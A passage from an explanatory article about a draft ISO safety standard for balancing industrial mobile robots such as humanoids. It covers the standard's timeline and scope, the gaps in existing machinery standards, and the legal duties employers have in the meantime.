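ISO approved the project in May 2025. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and Franklin expected publication around May 2028. The document is now a committee draft, so its requirements may still change. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that standards bodies also plan to adopt the first part as a European standard.

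Agility is helping to lead the work and a separate technical report for the United States and Canada. The people who build humanoids are among those who know the most about how they fall, but Agility also benefits if the standard suits its own design.

Until 2028, manufacturers have to combine standards that were written for other machines. In the proposal for the new standard, BSI notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. Manufacturers can still use the general standards for assessing machine risks and grading safety functions.

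In the meantime, OSHA's general duty clause still requires American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and a 129 kg robot that can fall over is an obvious one. European law requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, but each manufacturer has to work out how to demonstrate this for a robot that must balance to stay upright. Keeping people behind a barrier that can withstand the robot falling against it is still the easiest solution to justify.

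Even after ISO publishes the standard, it will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A restaurant that hires a dancing humanoid would be outside its scope, and so would the shop in Saratov.
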